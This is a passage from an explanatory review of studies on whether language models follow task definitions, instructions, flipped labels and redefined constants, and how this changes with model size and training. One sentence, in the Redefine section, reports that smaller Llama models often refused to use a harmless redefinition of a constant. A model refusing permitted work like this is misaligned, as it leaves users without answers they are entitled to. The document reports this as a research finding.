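If a model scores the same with and without a definition, it did not need the definition on that test, but it may still be able to use one. Two demonstrations may already have made the task clear, or the model may have learned during training to rely on something else. Kung and Peng trained and tested each model on the same kind of definition, so the near-equal scores show that a model can learn to manage with labels alone, but not what it would do with a definition containing information found nowhere else in the prompt.

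Webson and Pavlick concluded that the models were not simply ignoring the templates, because the models learned more slowly with null and misleading ones. But an irrelevant remark helped as much as a real instruction, so part of the benefit must come from something other than meaning. Punctuation may be one factor, since it had a large effect on the results with irrelevant templates.

They had also assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, 2023) tested this on 504 crowdworkers, not counting those who answered too quickly. People handled irrelevant remarks much as models do. With a remark about Middle English between the two sentences, people scored 79% on entailment, GPT-4 75% and T0++ 83%. Without a usable instruction, people seem to assume they are being asked about entailment.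 Good performance with irrelevant prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot understand instructions.

A single reply to a misleading prompt can show which task a person or model was doing if the stated task and the usual one have opposite answers. Webson and colleagues chose all their misleading examples this way. In one, a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe, according to the passage, but in the second sentence a female rabbit is called a buck. The stated task is to say whether the two texts share many words. The correct answer is yes, while the answer for the usual task, entailment, is no.

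People mostly followed the misleading instructions. T0++ and Flan-T5, another instruction-tuned model with 11B parameters, mostly kept judging entailment, and GPT-3.5 did too, though less so. GPT-4 responded more like people, but its results varied widely between instructions. When the prompt asked whether two texts had the same meaning, GPT-4 judged entailment every time, while people never did. OpenAI had published little about how it built either GPT model, so Webson and colleagues could not tell whether size, training data or human feedback caused the difference.

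In a small pilot study, eight students answered 32 questions each and learned after every answer whether it was correct for entailment. One student who had been asked about paraphrases soon worked out that the questions were about entailment and answered accordingly. Of those asked about grammar, one worked this out eventually and another remained confused. Labelled examples that contradict an instruction give people a good reason to abandon it, and the models in the earlier results that learned entailment from misleading templates may have been responding to the same kind of evidence.

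### Repetitions on current models

Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, removed the instruction from multiple-choice questions at test time, without any demonstrations. The instruction told the model to pick the correct option and reply with only its label. Lim and Lim varied the labels and counted only exact matches. Subtracting their scores gives the benefit of the instruction, in percentage points, for Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

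| Labels | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −2.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| I, II, III, IV | 0.1 | −2.2 | 20.0 | 41.6 | 25.9 | 26.2 |

With ordinary numbers the instruction hardly matters, because the layout of the question already shows what to do. With Roman numerals it helps a great deal from 3B upwards, most of all at 7B. The two smallest models gained nothing, scoring below 1% even with the instruction. The scoring exaggerates the apparent emergence of a new ability at 3B, because a model that knows the answer but writes it in the wrong form gets no credit. The benefit therefore largely reflects whether the model can keep to an answer format.

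Current models also do well with irrelevant prompts. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, used a language model to write prompts that avoided any mention of the task, kept the most successful ones and varied them over several rounds. They compared the results with PromptWizard, a method that optimizes prompts describing the task. These are average accuracies on seven tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge:

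| Model | PromptWizard | Unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 39.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.1 | 37.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 58.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.0 | 73.2 |

The largest model did better without a description of the task. But the task is already clear from a mathematics problem or a multiple-choice question, unlike the negation task described earlier, where the definition supplies an unusual meaning. Batorski and colleagues also selected the prompts using labelled data, and the prompts still included an instruction to answer the question and may have conveyed the answer format. A prompt selected on medical multiple-choice questions lowered OLMo's accuracy on school mathematics from 89.7% to 14.2%, perhaps because it made the model more likely to reply with a letter.

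The same experiments show that the 27B model can follow instructions it doesn't need. Batorski and colleagues told the models to answer every mathematics problem with a prime number, regardless of the correct answer. The 0.8B model gave a prime 13.4% of the time, about as often as with an unrelated prompt, while the 27B model did so 65.7% of the time. When the models were told to give a number below 10, the rates were 21.8% and 78.0%. Comparing accuracy with and without a task description would not have revealed this difference between the models.

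The most direct test of model size comes from Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*. They gave five Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8B to 27B, instructions that conflict with the usual task: choose an incorrect option, give the opposite sentiment, or return twice the answer to a mathematics problem. They first found the questions that each model answered correctly under ordinary instructions. The failure rate is the share of those questions for which the model still gave the ordinary answer after being told to do otherwise. On the three multiple-choice tests, averaged over three wordings of the instruction, it was:

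| Test | 0.8B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle (reading comprehension) | 95.7% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 79.8% | 0.5% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 70.6% | 1.4% |

A model that picked one of the four options at random would fail about 25% of the time. The smallest model therefore chose the correct answer more often than chance, while the largest chose it less often. Because the calculation leaves out questions the model could not answer, greater knowledge alone does not explain the improvement. The models also share a design and a training recipe, so comparing them isolates the effect of size much better than comparing T5 with LLaMA, or GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. Failure rates fell with size on the sentiment tests too, and the wording of the instruction mattered most between 4B and 9B.

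The results for mathematics are less clear. On MultiArith, a set of 180 arithmetic problems, the 27B model returned the original answer more often than the 9B model. The 0.8B model solved only 8.7% of these problems under ordinary instructions, so its failure rate is based on only about 16 problems. The measure is also lenient, because any number other than the original answer counts as following the instruction, even if it isn't twice that answer.

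In *Too Big to Fool*, Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024) compared models within one family and found that the larger ones were better both at following legitimate instructions and at resisting false information in the prompt. A larger model may therefore change its answer less than a smaller one when the prompt contains a false statement, but more when it contains an unusual instruction, so tests using one measure something different from tests using the other.

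## How training lowered the model size at which instructions help

The first experiments to compare model sizes suggested that only very large models could make much use of instructions. Other training methods soon produced gains in models with a small fraction of the parameters. Some of these experiments measure the definition benefit, while others measure the benefit of instruction tuning by comparing a model before and after it. The before-and-after comparisons do not show how much the instruction in a given prompt contributes.

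### GPT-3 and the symbol task

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with 125M to 175B parameters. The largest is usually called GPT-3. None had instruction tuning, so the prompt had to convey the task. In one task, the input was a word with a random punctuation mark or space between its letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and the model had to write the original word. They ran this task with and without a plain-language description and varied the number of demonstrations. They report that larger models made "increasingly effective use" of both the description and the demonstrations.

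They show this comparison as curves, without exact scores for the prompts that lacked a description. But a description can't add more points than the model scores with it, so the scores with one demonstration and a description put a ceiling on its benefit at each size:

| Model size | Words recovered with 1 demonstration (%) | Words recovered with 100 demonstrations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.00 | 0.11 |
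| 350M | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| 760M | 0.57 | 2.19 |
| 1.3B | 1.18 | 4.18 |
| 2.7B | 1.67 | 6.61 |
| 6.7B | 3.46 | 11.0 |
| 13B | 6.62 | 27.3 |
| 175B | 45.4 | 67.2 |

With one demonstration, the description added at most 6.62 points at 13B but could have added much more at 175B. However, with the description and no demonstration, even the 175B model recovered only 8.26% of the words.

The small models also score low for a reason unrelated to reading descriptions. GPT-3 processes text in pieces that average about 0.7 words, so solving this task requires identifying the letters in each piece. A model that can't do this will fail even if it interprets the request correctly. The benefit therefore probably grows with model size partly because larger models are better at spelling.

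Brown and colleagues also gave the 175B model definitions of invented words and asked it to use each word in a sentence. After reading that a "Gigamuru" is a Japanese musical instrument, for example, it wrote about receiving one from an uncle and playing it at home. All five of its sentences were at least plausible. This tests the use of a definition more directly, but the test is small, and Brown and colleagues did not report results for the smaller models.

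### FLAN and the harm to smaller models

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, applied instruction tuning to a 137B Google model and called the result FLAN. They took 62 existing datasets and sorted them into 12 types of task. For each dataset they wrote ten instruction templates, most of them one sentence long. To test FLAN on one type of task, they left every dataset of that type out of the tuning. Without demonstrations, FLAN outperformed the 175B GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

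They then repeated the tuning on models of 422M, 2B, 8B, 68B and 137B parameters. They trained each model on about 40 tasks of seven types and tested it on three other types: textual entailment, factual questions and commonsense reasoning. Tuning substantially improved the average score of the 68B and 137B models but lowered the scores of the three smaller ones. The 2022 paper that defined emergent abilities, also led by Jason Wei, includes this result as an example.

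Wei and colleagues suggest that the training tasks may have used up the smaller models' capacity and made them worse at new tasks. A larger model would have enough capacity left to learn to follow instructions in general. They did not test this explanation.

They did test whether the instructions mattered, by tuning the model without them. The scores below are averages over entailment, reading comprehension, factual questions and translation:

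| Text added to inputs during tuning | Text added at test time | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 55.2 |
| Name of task and dataset | Name of task and dataset | 47.0 |
| Name of task and dataset | Instructions | 46.6 |
| None | Instructions | 37.3 |

The 137B model therefore benefited from the instructions as well as from training on the tasks. The difference was largest on factual questions, where the model scored 56.6 after tuning with instructions and 25.5 after tuning on inputs and outputs alone. But Wei and colleagues report this comparison only for the full-size model. Tuning on 40 tasks may have hurt the smaller models with or without instructions, and the capacity explanation also concerns the number of tasks rather than the instructions.

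The choice of test tasks may also have affected where the threshold appeared. In many commonsense tests, the model has to finish a sentence, which it already learned to do in pretraining, so an instruction adds little. Tuning helped even the 137B model on only three of seven tests of commonsense reasoning and of working out what a pronoun refers to. Tests that depended more on instructions might have shown a benefit at a smaller size.

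Tuning can also raise scores by teaching a model what kind of answer to give. On one version of TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the untuned 137B model scored 18.4 without demonstrations and 55.1 with ten, while FLAN scored 55.0 without any. The untuned model could evidently already produce many of the answers, and on this dataset tuning raised the score about as much as ten demonstrations did.

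### Gains in smaller models

There was already evidence against a general threshold above 8B. Wei and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a 140M BART model, tuned on instructions and demonstrations, showed promising results on new tasks. They also mention T0, an 11B T5 model that improved on new tasks after similar tuning. In Webson and Pavlick's tests without labelled examples, even a 3B version of T0 did better with real instructions than with none.

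OpenAI's InstructGPT further lowered the model size at which instructions help. OpenAI trained GPT-3 models on answers written by people, then on human judgments of the models' own answers. In 2022 it reported that human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3B InstructGPT model to those of the 175B GPT-3. Later that year, Google released Flan-T5 in sizes from 80M to 11B and reported gains from tuning at every size.

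These projects differ in much more than model size:

| Model | Smallest size with a reported gain | Design | Training material |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 68B | Decoder only | About 40 tasks with short instructions |
| T0 | 3B | Encoder and decoder | Tasks with prompts from PromptSource |
| InstructGPT | 1.3B | Decoder only | Users' requests, human answers and human ratings |
| Flan-T5 | 80M | Encoder and decoder | More than 1,800 tasks, some with demonstrations or written-out reasoning |

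In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder processes the whole prompt, and each word can draw on the words before and after it. The decoder then writes the answer. A decoder-only model processes everything from left to right, so each word can draw only on earlier ones. This difference could affect how well a small model uses an instruction, but the table can't show whether it does, because the models also differ in training material.

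InstructGPT and FLAN were also tested differently, so InstructGPT's gain at 1.3B is compatible with FLAN's loss at 8B. Human raters judged InstructGPT on the kinds of requests that users send, and raters may prefer an answer for its tone or format as well as for following the instruction. FLAN was tested on standard datasets of types missing from its tuning.

### Size and number of tasks

Wang and colleagues provide a better comparison of sizes because they used one model family and one set of training tasks. They tuned five sizes of T5, from under 100M parameters to 11B. Scores on the 119 test tasks rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. The scores were 48.0 at 770M, 54.3 at 3B and 62.0 at 11B, a gain of about three to four points per doubling. The team found no size below which the trend broke down.

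They also found that more training tasks could make up for a smaller model. With all 757 training tasks, the 770M model did almost as well as a 3B model with 128 tasks, which scored 48.4. Adding more examples of the same tasks stopped improving performance at about 64 examples per task. Wei and colleagues similarly found that going from one to four datasets per type of task improved FLAN's performance by almost 10%, while adding more templates for the same datasets made little difference.

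These results are difficult to reconcile with the simplest form of the capacity explanation. If 40 tasks used up an 8B model's capacity, hundreds should have exceeded a 3B model's, but Wang and colleagues' 3B model kept improving as they added tasks. The small FLAN models may instead have overfit their training tasks. Wang and colleagues warn that training on many examples per task risks this, and FLAN's tuning allowed up to 30,000 per dataset. Nobody has tested this explanation on the FLAN models. The T5 prompts also included demonstrations, which may have made the new tasks easier.

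The size curve shows only scores after tuning, but judging whether tuning helped at a given size also requires the score before it. Wang and colleagues give T5's untuned score only at 11B, where it was 30.2, barely above the 28.5 for a program that copied the answer from a random demonstration. The tuned 770M model scored far higher than this untuned model with 14 times as many parameters, so tuning almost certainly helped at 770M too. But T5 starts from a low baseline because it was originally pretrained to fill gaps in text and continues text poorly. Tuning may therefore have had more to correct in T5 than in FLAN's base model, even though the T5 model in this comparison had received some extra training in continuing text.

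T0 is the clearest evidence that training can matter more than size. Like Wang and colleagues' largest model, it has 11B parameters and starts from T5, but it scored 32.3 on the same test tasks, about 30 points below that model and only about two points above the untuned model. Wang and colleagues suspect that T0's training prompts were too different in style from theirs. Their own model was trained with the same layout of definition and demonstrations used in the tests, which may explain some of its 30-point lead.

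The same study also shows how training affects the use of definitions at a fixed size. Each of these 3B models learned the same tasks from a different kind of prompt, and each then took a test with definitions and no demonstrations:

| Prompt used in training | Score with definition only |
|---|---|
| Definition only | 45.0 |
| Definition and two demonstrations | 42.1 |
| Name of dataset and task category | 33.3 |
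| Two demonstrations only | 22.4 |

The model trained on names scored 21.2 when tested with names, so definitions raised its score by 12.1 points even though its tuning had never included them. Training on definitions roughly doubled this gain, to the 23.8 points given earlier, without adding parameters. The model trained on demonstrations alone did worst, probably because it had learned to rely on demonstrations and the test didn't include them.

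Size may still determine which other parts of a prompt are useful. When Wang and colleagues added examples of wrong answers to the prompt, the 3B model's score stayed at 54.3. When they also explained why each example was right or wrong, the score fell to 52.6. They point to earlier work in which explanations did not help models that were too small, and leave open whether a more powerful T5 model would benefit.

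### Exercises that require a definition

In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to train models directly to use definitions. A language model rewrote passages from real documents as short exercises, and a second model checked them. The exercises define a label, term or rule and then ask a question that can be answered only from that definition. In one, California is called Wisconsin, Wisconsin is called Washington and Washington is called California, and the model must give California's new name. Some exercises convey the rule through demonstrations instead of a prose definition.

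Yang and colleagues tuned SmolLM2-1.7B, a small model from Hugging Face, on 57 million tokens of these exercises. As a control, they trained another copy on the original documents with the same schedule. Both copies classified texts from datasets absent from the exercises, with made-up symbols in place of the usual class names. Compared with the control, the exercises raised accuracy by 17.6 percentage points on TREC (types of question), 17.2 on DBpedia (types of encyclopedia entry) and 3.7 on Yahoo (topics of questions). They also raised accuracy on all three when the prompts swapped the meanings of the usual labels.

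The control rules out two simple explanations, extra training and familiarity with the subject matter of the documents. The improvement was fairly narrow, though. The model became better at using the meanings that a prompt gives to labels, but its scores fell by a few points on tests of reasoning about relations, some of which also require information from the prompt. On one of these tests, CLUTRR, which asks how members of a family are related, the score fell by 2.7 points in one of the training runs.

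The same training raised a 3B model's scores by 14.4 points on TREC and 6.1 on Yahoo. The smaller model gained more on TREC, but it may not have followed the labels better afterwards, since the 3B model may have started from a higher score. Yang and colleagues did not try the training on a wide range of model sizes, so it is unknown whether the same training would bring small and large models to the same level.

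### Size as a cause

The same study includes a test that separates model size from training more clearly. Each prompt defines word endings in an invented language. For instance, "big" adds "-or", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak". The prompt shows three of the four possible combinations of two features and asks for the fourth. The correct form for "big many wug" is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the ending of the nearest example, "big one", will write "wug-or-um". Yang and colleagues measured how much probability each model gave to the copied answer, as a share of the probability of the two answers together:

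| Family | Share for the copied answer, by model size |
|---|---|
| Pythia | 410M: 0.91, 1.4B: 0.75, 2.8B: 0.73, 6.9B: 0.83, 12B: 0.80 |
| OLMo-2 | 1B: 0.58, 7B: 0.21, 13B: 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 0.86, 1.5B: 0.49, 3B: 0.10, 7B: 0.02 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 0.50, 1.7B: 0.09, 4B: 0.01, 8B: 0.00 |

They conclude that the difference between models that copy and models that apply the definitions "is not a size effect", because the 12B Pythia model copies and the 1.7B Qwen3 model doesn't. This is true across families, but within OLMo-2 and both Qwen families, models copy less with each increase in size. Pythia is the only family that doesn't follow this trend. Size therefore seems to matter when the rest of the training is suitable, but a poor training recipe can cancel its effect.

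The amount of pretraining is one likely reason for the difference. Saved versions of OLMo-2-7B show how its behavior changed as it was trained on more text, with its size fixed. At first, the nearest example influenced its answer more than the requested meaning did. This reversed somewhere between 336B and 630B tokens, and its accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion. Pythia's training ended at 300B tokens, before either change occurred in OLMo-2-7B. More text is not always enough, since another 7B model, Amber, still tended to copy after 1.3 trillion tokens.

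Targeted training can produce the same change in much smaller models. Yang and colleagues continued the pretraining of a 360M model for about 1B tokens, replacing 3% of the text with synthetic documents containing definitions of endings followed by requests for particular forms. This raised the rate at which the model wrote the correct form from 0% to between 65% and 84%, depending on the version of the documents and the training run. The rate for the 12B Pythia model was 3%. Similar documents raised the 1.7B model's rate to 99%. Real passages that define a term and later use it had no such effect, so the training text had to include examples of answering questions with the definitions, as well as the definitions themselves.

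This skill did not carry over to other tests of combining rules, and the exercises that helped with made-up labels did not improve performance on the word endings. So the small models learned particular uses of definitions rather than a general ability to follow them. These experiments show that a model doesn't need many billions of parameters to use a definition, but size may still affect how much practice it needs and how widely it can apply what it learns. Larger models may learn some of these skills from ordinary pretraining, while smaller ones need exercises designed to teach them.

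## Flipped labels and redefined symbols

Larger models may be better at using definitions, but they may also have stronger priors (associations learned in training) for a definition to override. Some experiments test this by giving a word or symbol a new meaning in the prompt and checking whether the model uses it or falls back on the usual one. Two sets of results from 2023 conflict. In one, only the larger models abandoned the usual meaning, while in the other, larger models kept to it more than smaller ones did.

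### Labels flipped in the demonstrations

Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, changed the labels in the demonstrations and left the rest of the prompt alone. (Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, is the second author.) One of their tasks is to judge the sentiment of film reviews:

| Text in the prompt | Usual labels | Flipped labels | Unrelated labels |
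|---|---|---|---|
| "Contains no wit" | Negative | Positive | Foo |
| "Very good viewing" | Positive | Negative | Bar |
| "A smile on your face" | ? | ? | ? |

The model has to label the last line. With the usual labels, it can rely on what it already knows about the word "positive". With flipped labels, that knowledge leads to "Positive", but the demonstrations lead to "Negative". With "Foo" and "Bar", the labels convey nothing, so the model has to learn the pattern from the demonstrations. The prompt never states a label's new meaning, so the model has to infer it, usually from 16 demonstrations per label. These experiments therefore test how models use demonstrations rather than task definitions.

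Wei and colleagues tested five model families. GPT-3 came in four sizes, from about 350M to 175B parameters. Google's PaLM came in three, with 8B, 62B and 540B parameters, and Flan-PaLM is the instruction-tuned version of those three models. The other two were OpenAI's InstructGPT and its programming models, Codex, whose sizes OpenAI had not published. The researchers used seven classification tasks with 100 test examples each, and ran the flipped-label experiment on the six tasks with two labels.

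The researchers flipped a growing share of the labels in the demonstrations, from none to all. They did not flip the answer key, so a model that follows the flipped labels loses accuracy. With two labels, accuracy near 50% means the model follows neither the original nor the flipped labels consistently, and 0% means it follows the flipped labels every time.

With no labels flipped, the larger models were more accurate. As the share of flipped labels rose, the accuracy of small models stayed fairly flat and often didn't fall below 50%. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, the largest InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when all labels were flipped, which means it followed the flipped labels in 77.5% of cases. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override a prior emerges in large models.

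The evidence that size is the cause is weaker than this suggests. No GPT-3 model, not even the one with 175B parameters, fell clearly below 50%, so Wei and colleagues count them all as "small". The claim is therefore partly circular, because a model's behavior helps decide whether it counts as large. The InstructGPT models may also differ in more than size. PaLM is the best comparison, because Google trained all three sizes on the same data with the same procedure.

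The results for unrelated labels were similar. Small models lost much of their accuracy when "Foo" and "Bar" replaced the usual labels, while the largest lost very little. But the size a model needed to do the task at all varied by dataset. On an entailment dataset, PaLM scored about as well as random guessing at 8B and 62B and well above it at 540B. On a hate speech dataset, its accuracy made that jump between 8B and 62B. On four other datasets, including the film reviews, even small models could beat random guessing with only a few demonstrations.

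Instruction tuning improved performance with unrelated labels, most of all in the smallest model, where Flan-PaLM beat PaLM by 9.6% and almost matched the 62B PaLM. But it also made the models less likely to follow flipped labels. No Flan-PaLM model scored below random guessing, even with every label flipped. Wei and colleagues infer that tuning strengthens both the ability to learn new labels and the reliance on priors, but that it strengthens the reliance on priors more. This is plausible, because tuning had taught the models many tasks with labels in their ordinary sense. However, text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned, and it followed flipped labels more than any PaLM model, so the effect may depend on the kind of tuning.

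### A theory of noisy demonstrations

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical explanation in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* They analyze two highly simplified networks and conclude that small models use only the most important features of the input, while larger ones use more features and therefore pick up more noise.

The first network learns to predict a number from demonstrations. Its size is the rank r of a matrix, which is the number of independent directions in the input that the network can use. The best network of rank r uses the r directions along which the inputs vary most and ignores the rest. With M demonstrations in the prompt, and after training on long prompts, its expected squared error is approximately

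error ≈ R + (1/M) × [(r + 1)S + rR + rσ²].

S is the part of the signal that lies in the directions the network uses, R is the part it misses, and σ² is the amount of noise in the labels. A higher rank r makes R smaller, which helps if the extra directions matter for the task, but it also increases the noise term rσ²/M. With M = 16 demonstrations, raising σ² by 1 adds 2/16 = 0.125 to the error of a rank-2 network and 8/16 = 0.5 to the error of a rank-8 network.

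The second network classifies inputs by whether two hidden features have the same sign, and its size is the number of its attention heads, the units that relate parts of the prompt to each other. Suppose that a small network covers only the k most important features and a large one covers all d. The noise that gets through to the small network, as a fraction of the noise in the large one, is then

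(log₂ k + 1) / (log₂ d + 1).

If 2 of 8 features are important, the ratio is 2/4, so the small network picks up half as much noise.

This could explain why a few wrong labels harm larger models more, but not why larger models adopt a complete reversal. The theory treats wrong labels as random errors, whereas flipping every label replaces one consistent rule with another. Shi and colleagues' formulas imply that size doesn't affect how either network responds to a complete reversal. In the first network, each label multiplies one term of a sum, so reversing every label reverses the prediction whatever the rank. In the second, the units come in pairs with opposite signs, and their combined output stays the same when every label is reversed.

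In the same study, Shi and colleagues repeated the flipped-label test on Llama models of up to 70B parameters, with 16 demonstrations and five datasets. The larger models did better with correct labels and lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose. The pattern held with instruction tuning and was similar or stronger without it. The Llama models' sizes are public, so these results are firmer evidence of a link with size than those for InstructGPT and Codex.

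In another test, they added an irrelevant sentence to each film review and measured how strongly each model's last layer connected each sentence with the label. The 13B model connected the label mainly with the review, and the 70B model connected it with both sentences. This fits the idea that larger models take in more of the prompt, but the test compares only two models and doesn't show that these connections determine the answer.

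### Redefine and the Inverse Scaling Prize

The opposite result comes from a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest and its 11 winning tasks, chosen from 99 submissions. The paper measures size mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which rises with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. "Larger" therefore means something slightly different here than in most of the other experiments.

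Xudong Shen submitted Redefine, the task closest to a task definition. Each of its 1,244 items gives a familiar symbol or word a new meaning and asks a simple question about it. For example, one prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The model chooses between "4", which follows the new definition, and "3", which follows the usual one. Human annotators agreed with the intended answer on every item in a sample of at least 50.

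Every model family scored above chance at its smallest size and did worse at its largest. More than half ended at or below chance, including PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla. The curves are somewhat noisy, but they all trend downward. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models have stronger priors and therefore rely less on the prompt.

The smallest models may have done well without using the definition. The digits "462" appear in the prompt, while "3" appears only as a possible answer. A small model that tends to repeat recent text would choose "4" without connecting the question to the redefinition. In the experiments with invented word endings described earlier, smaller models in most families also copied the nearest example more often than larger ones. Larger models may therefore do worse on Redefine both because they copy less and because they know more about π.

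Another winning task, Resisting Correction, clearly rewards copying. The model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually repeated the mistake, and larger ones corrected it more often. In Memo Trap, the model has to end a famous quotation with a different word, such as ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Most model families got steadily worse at this with size, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. The prompt includes the required word, so a model can do well by repeating it, but the familiar ending makes that harder.

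### Swapped functions and negated questions

Miceli-Barone and colleagues carried out a related test with computer code. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023), they swapped the names of two built-in Python functions. The first line of one example is

len, print = print, len

After this line, "len" prints a value and "print" measures its length, so a program has to use len(print(x)) instead of the usual print(len(x)) to print the length of x. The researchers added such swaps to real functions from public code on GitHub. They then compared the probability each model gave to the original code, which the swap had made wrong, with the probability it gave to a corrected version. Models tended to give the wrong version a higher probability, and some did so more strongly as they grew.

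This test avoids some of the ambiguity of Redefine because Python's rules fix the meaning of the swap. Both versions also contain the same function names, which makes simple copying a less likely explanation for the correct answer. But the models had seen an enormous amount of code that uses these names normally and very little that swaps them. The test therefore shows how well a model handles an extremely unusual definition, which may not predict how it handles an ordinary one.

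Negated questions create another kind of conflict. For the NeQA task, Zhengping Zhou and Yuhui Zhang added "not" to 300 multiple-choice science questions, which reverses the correct answer. One item asks what a beagle is *not* a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models answered roughly at random. Beyond about 10²² training operations, many model families scored below chance because they chose the answer to the original question.

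McKenzie and colleagues explain this drop differently than Redefine does. They think a larger model learns an easier "distractor task", in this case recognizing that a beagle is a dog, before it learns to apply the negation. A small model can do neither and guesses, while the models that do worst have learned only the distractor task. On this view, the larger model hasn't lost an ability to handle negation, since the smaller one never had it.

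### Curves that turn upward

If this explanation is right, a still larger model might learn the other half. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tests this on all 11 tasks with PaLM models of 1B, 8B, 62B and 540B parameters. Performance followed a U-shape on six tasks, first falling with size and then improving. It improved throughout on one task and kept getting worse on four. Trends in smaller models are therefore a poor guide to larger ones.

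The upturn was often modest. McKenzie and colleagues note that on three of the six U-shaped tasks, Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. Redefine was among the four tasks on which performance did not turn upward at all. The distractor explanation also fits Redefine less well than NeQA. As a model grows, it may become able to work with new definitions, but its knowledge of the old meaning also increases. McKenzie and colleagues consider it hard to predict which will have the greater effect.

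When the prompt included one worked example, PaLM's scaling curves on the four remaining tasks became U-shaped or flat. Demonstrations did not always remove the problem. McKenzie and colleagues tried up to 72 of them with some models. For DeepMind's Gopher, demonstrations improved performance on Redefine at every size, but the largest models still didn't do best.

### Redefinition in later models

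*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 later models on a more extensive version of Redefine. It redefined 15 constants, such as π and the speed of light, and the conversions between units, such as the number of seconds in a minute. Some prompts gave a constant a new value, for example −10 for π. Others redefined one constant as another, for example π as Planck's constant.

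The questions had three levels of difficulty. The easiest usually asked for the first digit of the constant, as in Redefine. The next required a simple calculation, such as multiplying π by 3, and the hardest required several steps, such as finding the surface area of the Earth. An answer counted as "anchored" if it would have been correct before the redefinition.

The table shows the percentage of anchored answers for the smallest and largest models of two families and one model in between. The models had no demonstrations, and the assigned values were the least realistic, such as −10 for π.

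| Question and redefinition | Answer format | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Llama 405B | Mistral 7B | Mistral Large 123B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest, new value | Free | 0 | 7 | 0 | 33 | 33 |
| Easiest, new value | Multiple choice | 27 | 13 | 0 | 47 | 20 |
| Hardest, new value | Free | 13 | 13 | 27 | 27 | 53 |
| Hardest, new value | Multiple choice | 33 | 40 | 53 | 40 | 67 |
| Hardest, swapped constants | Free | 20 | 33 | 53 | 27 | 73 |
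| Hardest, swapped constants | Multiple choice | 20 | 73 | 93 | 20 | 67 |

Stringli and colleagues conclude that anchoring increases with size, and on the hardest questions it clearly does. But on the easiest questions with a new value, which most resemble the original Redefine items, it stays about the same or falls. Llama 405B gave no anchored answers to these questions in either format, meaning that it never fell back on the usual value of the constant, though it may have made other errors.

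Each percentage is based on only 15 questions, so a single answer changes it by almost seven points. Larger models also answered more of the original questions correctly, and a model is unlikely to repeat an original answer it couldn't give before. Before any redefinition, Llama 8B, 70B and 405B answered 8, 12 and 11 of the hardest questions correctly in the free format. After the constants were swapped, they gave 3, 5 and 8 anchored answers. Most of the increase in anchored answers between 8B and 70B could therefore come from higher accuracy on the original questions, but the increase between 70B and 405B could not.

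Small models also refused more often. Among Llama 8B's completely wrong free-form answers, 56% on average were refusals to use the new definition, compared with 39% for Llama 70B and 1% for Llama 405B. Refusals don't count as anchored answers, so they make small models look less anchored to the old meaning. But refusals explain only part of the trend, because the Llama models almost never refused when given demonstrations, and the larger ones still anchored more on the hardest multiple-choice questions.

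A more serious problem is that many of the hardest questions don't mention the redefined symbol. If a prompt redefines π as −10 and asks for the surface area of the Earth, the usual answer is arguably correct, because redefining a symbol doesn't change the Earth's size. Stringli and colleagues count that answer as anchored. Another prompt asks for the diagonal of a square after redefining the square root of 2. A model that treats this as a question about geometry will give the ordinary answer. Larger models may do this more often, which would produce the reported trend even if they understood the redefinition.

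Prompting models to reason step by step did not reduce anchoring, and the extended thinking mode of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet made only a slight difference. Even without that mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet anchored less than its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the hardest questions with swapped constants, 40% of its answers in the free format were anchored, compared with 60% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although it answered slightly more of the original questions correctly. Anthropic has not published the sizes of these models, so the improvement can't be attributed to size.

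Models from around the end of 2025 still made occasional mistakes with very short redefinitions. For *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 questions on logic and digital circuits, some of which redefined operators. Claude Haiku 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro each followed the definition in 85.7% of the questions with redefined operators, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 71.4%. These percentages suggest that there were seven such questions, and that Gemini got two wrong and the other models one each.

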